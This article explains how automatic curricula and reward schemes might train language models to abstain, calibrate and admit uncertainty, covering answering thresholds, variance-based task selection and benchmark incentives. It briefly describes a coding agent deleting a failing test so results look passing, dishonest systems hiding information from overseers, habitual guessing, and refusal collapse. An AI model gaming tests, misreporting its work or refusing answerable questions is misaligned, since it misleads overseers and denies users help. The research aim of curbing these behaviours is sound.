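# Automated curricula for training honesty and oversight-relevant behaviour

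## What is a curriculum, and why would honesty need one?

In machine learning, a curriculum is a rule that determines which tasks a learner trains on, in what order or proportion, or how the reward changes during training. The term comes from schooling, where children learn addition before algebra. In an automatic curriculum, an algorithm makes these choices and revises them as the learner's performance changes. Developers have mostly used curricula to teach skills such as mathematics and coding. Whether a curriculum can also teach a language model to admit its mistakes or what it does not know is a newer and much less settled question.

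### How a language model learns from reward

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then refine it in a second stage, post-training. Much of that stage is reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring outputs more likely. One round goes roughly like this:

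1. The program picks a task, say a maths problem with a known answer.
2. The model attempts it several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and all the rollouts for one task form a group. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the rollouts differ.
3. A grader gives each rollout a number, the reward. For problems with checkable answers the usual scheme is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.
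4. The program compares each reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the model so that rollouts above the average become more likely and rollouts below it less likely.

Methods that make rewarded outputs more likely in this way are called policy gradient methods, where "policy" means how a learner chooses what to do. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right ones score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below, and the update makes the model more likely to do what it did in the two right ones. If all eight had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

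A curriculum can act at the first step or the third. The simplest training program has no curriculum and draws tasks at random from a fixed set, scoring them the same way throughout. At the first step, an automatic curriculum might track the model's pass rate on each problem, which is the share of its attempts that succeed when it has to answer, and give it more of the problems it solves about half the time. A curriculum that acts at the third step is a reward schedule. It can change what earns points without changing the tasks, for instance by punishing wrong answers lightly at first and heavily later.

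### Four answers to one question

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three tries: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. There are four replies to consider from a model whose training text never mentioned the date.

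| Reply | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| "15 June." | No | No, it passes off a guess as knowledge |
| The true date, stated just as flatly | Yes, by luck | No, for the same reason |
| "15 June, but that's a guess, about one chance in 365." | No | Yes |
| "I don't know." | Neither right nor wrong | Yes |

An answer is accurate if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches the information the model has, including how reliable that information is. An answer can be either one without the other. For example, a model that learned a wrong date from a faulty web page could repeat it honestly.

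The third reply involves calibration, which is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A model's calibration must likewise be measured over many questions, because a single answer cannot show it. In the last reply, the model abstains, meaning it declines to answer. Abstaining is honest here only because the model has no basis for an answer. If a model gave the right date every time it had to answer, but said "I don't know" when it had the choice, it would be misleading its user without making a factual error.

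Honesty is the hardest of these four properties to train because a grader cannot observe it directly. A grader can check an answer against a key, count abstentions, and compare stated confidence with results. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, listed a formal definition of honesty among the open problems in its 2025 research agenda. It also observed that debate, a training method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, currently targets correctness rather than honesty. Most experiments on training honesty therefore train a measurable stand-in, usually abstention or calibration, and their results apply to honesty only as far as the stand-in tracks it.

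### What overseers depend on

The same agenda explains why honesty matters. A dishonest system can hide the information its overseers need to judge whether it is safe. People can ask an honest system whether a proposed action might cause harm, or let it do safety research without fearing sabotage. UK AISI adds that honesty is not enough, because an AI researcher could be honest but wrong.

In day-to-day work, this means a handful of behaviours. When a model admits uncertainty, reviewers know where to look, which matters when there is far more output than anyone can check. Reporting errors and shortcuts matters most when the finished product gives no hint of them. For example, if a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, the test summary still shows every test passing. Asking for missing information keeps a model from silently making it up. Handing a task back lets someone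 better placed take it on.

There is some evidence that letting a model hand back questions is worthwhile. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a family of small models with different penalties for wrong answers. They gave each question to the most cautious model first and passed it to the next most cautious whenever a model abstained. On hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, the chain reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 queries per question. That is close to what they got by sampling sixteen answers and taking a majority vote. The method depends on models abstaining on questions they would otherwise get wrong, because abstaining at random only adds delay.

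### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Some of the false answers that models invent come from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted well to its training text will make errors about arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts, even if the text contains no mistakes. The error rate is at least roughly the share of such facts that occur only once in the text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. But the theorem covers only pretrained models and doesn't show that the errors must persist after further training. For example, a program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything.

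Post-training does not remove them, according to Kalai and colleagues, because of how answers are scored. If a scoring scheme gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining can never beat a guess that has some chance of being right. They compare this to an exam with no deduction for wrong answers, where a student would be foolish to leave a blank.

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. In a group of eight rollouts, one is right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125, so the right rollout scores 0.875 above average and the other seven score 0.125 below it. The update therefore discourages "I don't know" exactly as strongly as a wrong answer. Over thousands of tasks, this gradually removes any tendency to abstain that the model had from pretraining.

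Public benchmarks add to this, since developers compete on them. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, which uses a model to grade responses against a rubric, gives partial credit at best. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. The guesser ranks higher, with 64 points to 60, and the leaderboard does not show that it made 36 false statements. Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail or asking the user to clarify, so it discourages these behaviours as well as abstention.

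The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same diagnosis when it launched its own benchmark. It sensibly distinguished made-up facts from attempts at code that may not work, which are often useful because someone can run the program to check.

### The answering threshold

The obvious repair is to make wrong answers cost something. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −λ, where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the error penalty. If the model's chance of being right is p, then answering earns on average

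p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p − λ(1 − p) is above 0. Rearranged, that is

p > λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, also called Chow's threshold after C. K. Chow, who worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of p.

| Error penalty λ | Threshold | p = 60% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
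|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With λ = 0, a model should always answer, as under the ordinary scheme. With λ = 9, a model that has an 80% chance of being right should abstain. The right value of λ depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a right one, and that ratio is presumably much higher for a drug dose than for a pub quiz.

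Test-makers can also choose a confidence threshold t first, then set the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t), so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds t. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state t in each question's instructions. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, but the formula yields 3.) They argue that one model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. If the threshold is unstated, the test-makers' choice of penalty determines whether cautious or bold models score best.

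Telling models about the penalty for wrong answers did little to make them abstain when Mohamadi and colleagues tested eleven leading models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The questions came from school arithmetic, medical exams and graduate-level science. The prompt stated the penalty, allowed abstention and asked for the highest expected score. Even with penalties as high as 100, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At λ = 100, a model that gets 10% of its answers wrong averages about −9 points per question, while abstaining on every question would earn 0. The paper concludes that the habit of answering is a product of training and that only training will change it. The case is strong for these models, because they could follow the required format and sometimes reasoned about their own uncertainty, but still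 answered.

### How often current models guess

The best current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. It is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined to answer.

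By that measure, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in mid-November and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra. The rates for Google's models were far lower, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Rates for leading models of the same season thus differ by a factor of more than ten, which shows that the high rates at some companies are not due to a limit of the technology.

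Which of these models looks best depends on the size of the penalty. Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Anthropic's current flagship, answered 68% of the questions correctly and Gemini 4 Carbon 58%, so Fable wins easily with no penalty. The benchmark's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to λ = 1, and there Carbon leads by 54 to 46. The differences between the models' accuracy and net scores imply that Fable answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and Carbon about 4 or 5%. At λ = 3, Carbon would score around 44 and Fable close to zero.

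A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model is honest, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. The rate should therefore be reported with accuracy or with coverage, the share of questions a model answers. Argon's 4% rate came with an accuracy 10 points below Carbon's, and the published figures do not show how many of its abstentions were on questions it could have answered.

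The phrase "hallucination rate" also means different things in different places. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2% and, later the same day, as 2%. The same model scored 50% on the Artificial Analysis test, so OpenAI was evidently counting something else.

Leaderboard incentives have begun to shift slightly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave factual accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5% in the October 2026 version of its main index. Artificial Analysis (2026) went further in a smaller index for models that make automated decisions. It adopted a headline score that depends on the model's confidence as well as its correctness, and it allowed models to decline in one of the component tests. A developer trying to raise a model's score on the main index still gains more from a correct guess than from an appropriate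 "I don't know".

### Two kinds of difficulty

If training has to change the habit, a curriculum is one candidate for doing it. Curriculum designers usually judge the difficulty of a task by the model's pass rate, which measures how likely the model is to solve it. For honesty, the difficulty of a behaviour also matters, meaning how unlikely the model is to show it at all. A model might have a pass rate of 99% on a simple sum and near zero on an obscure birthday, and abstain on fewer than 1% of attempts at either. The sum is an easy task and the birthday is a hard one, but abstention is a difficult behaviour on both, even though only the birthday calls for it.

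Rare behaviours are a problem because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviours that appear in the rollouts. If a model abstains 1% of the time and the program samples eight rollouts per task, about 92% of groups will contain no abstention. Those groups may teach the model which answers to avoid, but they contain no example of abstaining for the update to reward. If the model abstains one time in a thousand, more than 99% of groups will contain no abstention. Raising the penalty does not directly help, because a reward for abstaining has no effect until the model abstains.

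A curriculum can act on either kind of difficulty. Choosing questions by pass rate controls how often abstaining is the better choice. With λ = 3, the model should abstain on a question it solves 40% of the time and answer one it solves 90% of the time. A bad mix of these questions can lead to refusal collapse, where the model abstains on almost everything, including questions it could answer. To act on the difficulty of the behaviour, a curriculum might begin with prompts that invite abstention and later remove the invitation, or start with questions so plainly unanswerable that even a confident model sometimes abstains.

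Abstention may not need a curriculum. Mohamadi and colleagues draw training problems at random and hold λ fixed throughout, so they use no curriculum in the sense used here. They do add a sentence to every prompt permitting "I don't know", which makes abstention less rare from the start. With λ = 1, a small model trained on logic puzzles learned to abstain on about 60% of the complex ones and 10% of the simpler ones, and its overall error rate fell from 15% to below 2%. When one sentence in the prompt can elicit a behaviour and an answer key can score it, a curriculum is worth the trouble only if it improves on training without one. A curriculum is more plausibly needed for behaviours without an answer key, such as "confessions" in which a model reports its own shortcuts, because the grader may not know that there was anything to report.

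## Why should tasks of intermediate difficulty teach the most?

Most automatic curricula favour tasks that a model sometimes solves. The usual justification is that training works by comparing rollouts of the same task, and the rewards differ most when about half of the rollouts succeed. This reasoning is sound, but it offers little guidance on behaviours that a model almost never shows.

### Variance and zero-update groups

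Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model's pass rate on a question is p. The average reward is then p, so a right answer lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If p is the model's success rate on a question, p(1 − p) is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Many researchers call this quantity the question's "learnability", though the name somewhat assumes that questions of intermediate difficulty teach the most.

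The model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail, and *BV-Blend* (2026) gives a short proof that the same holds whenever all the rollouts get the same reward. Penalising wrong answers therefore makes no difference when every rollout is wrong. If eight wrong rollouts each lose 3 points, the average is also −3, so the model still learns nothing. With a right-or-wrong reward, the chance that all eight rollouts get the same reward is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, where p is the chance that a rollout is right.

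| Pass rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance that all eight agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 25% or 75% | 0.19 | 10% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 66% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 92% |

At a pass rate of 5%, two thirds of the groups give no update. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to set its middle band at pass rates of 20% to 80%, where at least 83% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. The updates at low pass rates are also less reliable. At 5%, about 83% of the mixed groups contain exactly one right answer, and *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that updates based on so few successes are noisy.

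A curriculum has to estimate p, and its estimates can be right on average but wrong for every question. Suppose the model solves half the questions in a set 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. A predictor that cannot tell the halves apart would predict 50% for every question, yet about 92% of the groups would give no update. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) avoids this by training its predictor on how much the rewards in a group vary.

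### How far one update can move the model

A toy model shows why the variance affects the size of the update as well as its chance of being zero. In the model, a single adjustable number θ sets the pass rate through the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the pass/fail result. Policy gradient training moves θ in proportion to the slope, and the pass rate changes by the slope times that movement, so one update raises the pass rate in proportion to [p(1 − p)]². A question with a 50% pass rate therefore improves about 28 times as fast as one with a 5% pass rate.

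Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many developers use, also divides each rollout's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). This gives more weight to questions whose rewards vary little. In the toy model, the exponent falls from 2 to 3/2, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also derives for GRPO, and the advantage of the 50% question shrinks from 28-fold to 12-fold. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Restoring the Sweet Spot* that the size of the update itself scales with √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO. The peak stays at 50%, but a question at 5% gets 44% of the update that a question at 50% gets, compared with 19% without the division.

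*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for real networks, which have billions of adjustable parameters. The improvement from one update is at most the variance times a second factor, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's choice of words. In the toy model the second factor is also p(1 − p), which is where the square comes from. The proof assumes that the reward comes only at the end of an answer, that the step is small, and that the overlap between the gradients for two words is uncorrelated with the product of the credit they receive. Since the result is an upper limit, a question with no variance cannot teach the model anything, but high variance does not guarantee that it will learn.

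### The learnability proposition

In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) look for a minimum instead. They consider training that rewards right answers but penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

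The ideal policy under this scheme multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Right answers become more likely by a factor of e^(1/β) relative to wrong ones. An output with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

Bae and colleagues measure learnability as the KL divergence D between the starting model and this ideal. For a right-or-wrong reward it works out as

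D = ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β.

They show that D is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which peaks at p = 50%. When p is 0 or 1, D is zero, because the ideal policy only reweights what the model already does. They also show that if rewards follow a bell curve, D is exactly the variance divided by 2β², so the idea extends beyond right-or-wrong grading.

The proof assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1 and drops the higher-order terms, so the result is an approximation, not a true minimum. At β = 1 and p = 50%, for example, D is 0.120, which is below the stated minimum of 0.125. The location of the peak depends on the same assumption. The exact formula peaks at a pass rate of about 42% when β = 1, and at about 10% when β = 0.1. So when the penalty on drift is weak, the model has the most to gain from questions it usually fails.

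Multiplied by β, D also equals the total gain available from perfect training on that question, however long the training takes, rather than the gain from one update. The proposition gives good reason to avoid questions that the model always or never solves, but only weak reason to aim for exactly 50%.

### The 85% rule

A better-known figure, from psychology and neuroscience, is about 85%. *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) concluded that some learners improve fastest when they get that share of their training tasks right. The learner in the paper makes two-way choices, such as whether a cloud of dots on a screen is drifting left or right.

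The derivation is short:

1. Each item carries evidence of strength Δ for the correct option. The learner perceives Δ plus random noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and errs when the total falls below zero. The error rate is Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.
2. Learning reduces the noise. Write s = 1/σ for the learner's precision. As s rises, the error rate falls at the rate Δ·φ(sΔ), where φ is the height of the bell curve.
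3. The teacher chooses Δ to make that rate as large as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives sΔ = 1, so the best item has Δ = σ.
4. The error rate there is Φ(−1), or 15.87%, which means an accuracy of about 84%.

As the learner improves, σ shrinks and the items that teach the most become harder, but the optimal accuracy stays the same. The peak is fairly broad. By the same formula, learning is 89% as fast at 75% accuracy as at the optimum, 70% as fast at 95%, and only 40% as fast at 60%.

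The optimum differs from 50% because guessing between two options already achieves 50%. An item with that accuracy carries no evidence, and greater precision would not help. Guessing would almost never give the right answer to a maths problem that the model has to write out, so a 50% pass rate there reflects a real but unreliable skill. In a curriculum that mixes question formats, a filter that keeps questions with pass rates between 25% and 75% would therefore keep true-or-false questions on which the model is only guessing.

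The rule applies to learners that use gradient descent to reduce their error rate on two-way choices, one item at a time. Wilson and colleagues confirmed it in simulations of a one-layer network, a two-layer network sorting handwritten digits, and a model of how monkeys learn to judge motion, but did not test it on people. The optimal accuracy falls to 82% or 75% for two other noise distributions. A perfect Bayesian learner remembers all the evidence and weighs it together, so it learns equally well from the same items in any order. Language models trained with groups of open-ended answers don't meet the rule's conditions, so 85% is not a sensible target for them.

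### Equal pass rates, unequal lessons

If the pass rate determined how much a task teaches, tasks with the same pass rate would be equally useful. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Solvability* with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They sorted tasks into three bins by initial pass rate, then split each bin in half by how much the model had improved on each task in a short trial run. The two halves had almost identical average initial pass rates. The researchers then trained the model on each half separately. The table gives the results for mathematics, as peak accuracy averaged over six benchmarks.

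| Average initial pass rate | Trained on tasks that had improved less | Trained on tasks that had improved more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 33.8% | 43.4% |
| 17% | 36.1% | 39.1% |
| 68% | 38.7% | 39.8% |

The tasks that had improved more also did better in all three bins for logic puzzles. The highest peak in mathematics came from tasks the model almost never solved at first. At that pass rate, with the study's sixteen rollouts per task, about 97% of groups would initially give no update.

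This is probably because pass rates change during training. Progress on one task raises the pass rate on others, so the model can then start learning from them. The gains from the hardest tasks came late, since the model's average accuracy over the whole run was lower with them than with the better tasks in the other two bins. These are averages of two runs on one small model, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But the variance formula describes only the next update, while a curriculum designer cares about the whole run.

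### The coin-flip problem

A task can also have high variance and teach nothing. Suppose a training set is full of questions like "I have just tossed a fair coin. Was it heads or tails?" The model is right half the time, so the variance is at its maximum and more than 99% of groups produce an update. If the coin landed heads, the update favours "heads", but the next question is equally likely to push the other way, so over many questions the updates cancel out. A curriculum that maximises p(1 − p) would still pick these questions first.

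More knowledge would reduce some kinds of uncertainty but not others. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar coin. More tosses reveal whether the coin is biased, but the next toss is still random. The pass rate alone cannot distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty. *No Regrets* (2024), which uses p(1 − p) to choose levels for game-playing and robot-navigation agents, therefore limits its method to settings with no randomness and only two outcomes. Exam questions with wrong answer keys, or with several defensible answers, cause a milder form of the same problem.

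Some researchers therefore prefer to select tasks by learning progress, which is how fast performance is changing. Learning progress on coin flips is zero, so the curriculum selects other tasks. The survey *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas et al., 2020) lists this robustness as an advantage over selecting for intermediate difficulty, along with not having to define "intermediate".

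But learning progress is hard to measure. A 50% pass rate estimated from eight rollouts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 25. To detect a 5-point improvement reliably, a program would need about 800 rollouts at each of the two times. *PAC* (2026) combines learning progress with a second signal that serves the same purpose as variance. Without that signal, accuracy fell on the two benchmarks where rewards rose slowly and the progress estimates were noisier. Selecting tasks by variance is sometimes wrong, but selecting them by progress requires far more data, or some pooling across similar tasks.

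For honesty, however, the coin flip is a valuable question. There is a correct response to it, which is to say that heads and tails are equally likely. A right-or-wrong reward cannot teach this, but a reward for stated confidence can. One such reward is based on the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated probability of heads and the outcome, counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Over many fair tosses, a model that states a probability c loses on average

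0.25 + (c − 0.5)².

The average penalty per toss is 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.41 for stating 90%. On any single toss, a model that claims certainty still has an even chance of the best score, so it takes many questions to teach the model that stating 50% is better.

Abstention works in a similar way. With an error penalty of λ = 3, guessing on a coin flip loses 1 point on average, so the model should decline to answer.

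Progress on a task therefore depends on the reward. A model can't become more accurate at predicting a fair coin flip, so a curriculum that selects tasks by progress in accuracy would discard it. But the model can improve its Brier score a lot on the same task, until it learns to say 50%. A developer who wants calibrated models and uses such a curriculum would lose some of the best material for training calibration.

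### When the behaviour itself is rare

All these arguments apply to tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds. If a model says "I don't know" only once in 1,000 rollouts, about 0.8% of groups of eight rollouts (1 − 0.999⁸) will contain that answer, so the update has almost nothing to reinforce.

Choosing tasks with middling pass rates may not change this, because a model can answer a question correctly half the time and still abstain on it as rarely as on any other. The curriculum would still produce plenty of updates, but nearly all of them would compare right answers with wrong ones. If the model abstains somewhat more often on questions it finds hard, selecting hard questions would help a little, but even if the rate tripled to 0.3%, only 2.4% of groups would contain an abstention.

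The variance argument does apply to abstention if we use the rate q at which the model abstains on a prompt, instead of its pass rate. For a reward that depends only on abstaining, the variance is q(1 − q), which is about 250 times smaller at q = 0.001 than at its maximum, q = 0.5. A curriculum for abstention should therefore select prompts on which the model sometimes abstains, whatever its pass rate.

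Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the average update for a prompt approaches zero as the spread of its rewards does, even if the model's behaviour is far from ideal. A shortage of examples is only part of the problem, because reinforcement learning was still extremely slow on inputs with little reward spread in small classification problems where they could compute the average update exactly, without sampling. For a simplified linear model, training time grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the reward variance, but only with the logarithm of that quantity when the model learns by imitating correct answers.

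This is a strong reason to begin with demonstrations, which are written examples of the desired response that the model learns to imitate. Imitation raises the probability of a response directly, so the model doesn't have to produce it first. On a set of questions about stories, Razin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone reached an average reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when demonstrations came first. When the imitation phase used only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps, the later reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward that followed a full imitation phase. Larger steps, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output did not solve the problem. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages may not hold for newer, larger ones, but the theorem does not depend on model size.

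The developer can also add an invitation to abstain to the prompt. If this raises the abstention rate from 0.1% to 20%, the share of groups of eight with at least one abstention rises from 0.8% to 83%. The developer must then get the model to abstain without the invitation, either by phasing it out or by self-distillation, which Liu and colleagues study for science questions and tool use. In self-distillation, the same model serves as teacher and student, with extra information in the teacher's prompt only, and training moves the student's word choices towards the teacher's. Liu and colleagues used feedback, such as a correct solution, as the extra information. An invitation to abstain could presumably be used instead, though they did not try this.

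The most direct remedy is to sample more rollouts.

| Abstention rate | Groups of 8 with an example | Groups of 500 with an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 39% |
| 1% | 8% | 99% |
| 5% | 34% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 83% | nearly 100% |

Groups of 500 have some precedent, since Foster and colleagues mention a training method, VinePPO, that uses roughly that many attempts per question. But if the model abstains once in 1,000 attempts, it takes 693 rollouts to have an even chance of seeing at least one abstention, about 87 times as many as in a group of eight. Much of that computation goes into finding a behaviour that a few demonstrations or one sentence in the prompt could produce. More rollouts make better sense afterwards, when the behaviour appears in a few per cent of attempts and the developer wants less noisy updates.

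## How do automatic curricula choose the next task, and do they work?

Most of the rules that automatic curricula use to choose tasks come from research on simulated robots and video games, where a task is a place to reach or a maze to solve. Developers now use these rules to choose maths problems and puzzles for language models. The rules often help, though by less than the headline figures suggest, and improving on random order is surprisingly hard.

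### Keeping tasks inside a band

The simplest rule keeps the tasks that the learner solves some of the time. Florensa, Held and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2018, usually called GoalGAN. Their learners included a simulated four-legged robot that earned a reward only when it reached a target point in a maze, so at first almost every target was hopeless. GoalGAN repeats four steps:

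1. The robot attempts a batch of goals.
2. The program marks a goal as suitable if the robot reaches it in 10% to 90% of attempts.
3. A generative adversarial network, which learns to produce new examples resembling a given set, proposes fresh goals like the suitable ones.
4. The robot trains on these, along with some older goals so that it does not forget them.

As the robot improves, the suitable goals move further along the maze. If the robot reaches no goal at the start, the second step marks nothing, so Florensa and colleagues first gave the network places that an untrained robot happened to reach. The rule also has the coin-flip problem, because a goal that the robot reaches half the time by luck looks the same as one it has half learned.

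### Following learning progress

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues proposed a different rule in *Teacher–Student Curriculum Learning* (2017). A "teacher" program tracks the learner's score on each subtask and favours the subtask whose score is changing fastest. It counts falling scores as well as rising ones, so it returns to skills the learner is forgetting.

One common way to measure the change is to keep two running averages of the success rate, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly. If success on a task climbs from 20% to 60%, the fast average might be 55% and the slow one 35%, and this 20-point gap leads the curriculum to choose the task often. When success levels off at 95%, the averages converge and the curriculum stops choosing the task. If success later slips to 80%, the gap reopens and the curriculum chooses the task again.

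In the 2017 experiments, this kind of teacher matched or beat a carefully hand-made curriculum for adding long numbers. It also trained an agent to solve a Minecraft maze that the agent could not learn to solve by practising on that maze alone.

The rule needs many attempts to measure progress, and it can also leave the hardest tasks with too little training. If a learner solves a task once in a thousand attempts, both averages stay near zero and the rule does not select it, whether the task is impossible or the learner has not yet begun to improve. A model that almost never says "I don't know" would show the same lack of measured progress. Designers usually reserve a share of training for tasks chosen at random, which helps only if that share is large enough to produce some successes.

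### Seeking regret

Regret is the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the learner's actual score. If a perfect agent would score 1.0 in a maze and the learner scores 0.3, the regret is 0.7. An impossible maze has zero regret because a perfect agent would fail too. The regret is also zero for guessing a coin flip if the learner guesses as well as anyone could. In principle, a curriculum that picks high-regret tasks avoids both impossible tasks and those that depend purely on chance.

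Regret is hard to compute because nobody knows the best achievable score. PAIRED (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates that score with a second agent. One network designs a maze and two agents attempt it. The designer's reward is the second agent's score minus the first's, so it gets no reward for a maze that neither can solve. But the estimate is too low when the second agent is weak. If a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it yet, its estimated regret is zero and the designer gets no reward for proposing it. Training three networks against each other is also unstable.

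Prioritised level replay (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) draws levels at random instead of using a designer. It scores each level by how far the learner's results differed from its own predictions, then replays the levels with the highest scores. It also revisits levels whose scores are out of date. Later researchers used such scores as an easily computed approximation of regret, but *No Regrets* found that in practice these approximations correlated with success rate instead, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

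Applying regret to honesty would require knowing the best answer a model could have given with the information it has, which is about as hard to determine as whether the model was honest.

### Self-play

In self-play, a learner trains against itself or a recent copy. In a game such as Go, this produces a curriculum automatically, because an equal opponent wins about half the time at every level of skill.

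For tasks without an opponent, one copy of a model can set problems for another. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a single language model writes and solves coding puzzles, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, compared with 0.5 for one solved half the time. This pushes the setter towards puzzles that the solver can only just solve.

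Self-play depends on sound tasks, but a setter can earn its reward with obscure or repetitive puzzles that teach little, and it can get the answers wrong when no interpreter supplies them. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 task generators by hand, which avoids incorrect problems and checkers written by a model. They also had leading models write generators, but these were not reliable enough without human help.

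### Filtering questions for language models

The band rule suits language models because reinforcement learning already samples several rollouts per question, which gives an estimate of the pass rate. Bae and colleagues' online difficulty filtering samples 16 rollouts per question and keeps the question if the share of correct answers falls inside a band. It repeats this until it has 16 suitable questions, then updates the model. Without this refilling, a strict filter would leave some updates with very little data.

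A diagram in the paper illustrates the method with a band of 25% to 75%, but the experiments used other bands. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, after training with GRPO.

| Questions kept, by pass rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All questions | 26.3% |
| All except those always failed | 24.9% |
| All except those always solved | 24.2% |
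| Between 0% and 100%, excluding both ends | 27.3% |
| 10% to 90% | 28.4% |
| 20% to 80% | 29.8% |
| 30% to 70% | 30.1% |
| 40% to 60% | 29.9% |

The 30–70% band also helped a 7-billion-parameter model, raising its average from 39.6% to 41.8%.

Groups that all fail or all succeed give the model no signal about correctness, so discarding either kind should do no harm. Yet discarding only one kind lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 2.1 points in the second and third rows, while discarding both raised it by 1.0. Small extra rewards for format and language may explain part of this, but run-to-run variation of a point or two is a more likely explanation. The steady rise in accuracy as the band narrows is better evidence than any single row.

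The paper's headline improvement of up to 12 points is the larger model's rise from 34.9% to 47.0% on AMC, a set of school competition problems. But 34.9% is the score before any reinforcement learning. Ordinary GRPO reached 42.2%, so the filter added 4.8 points. The smaller model's 10-point gain on AIME, a harder competition, amounts to three more questions out of 30.

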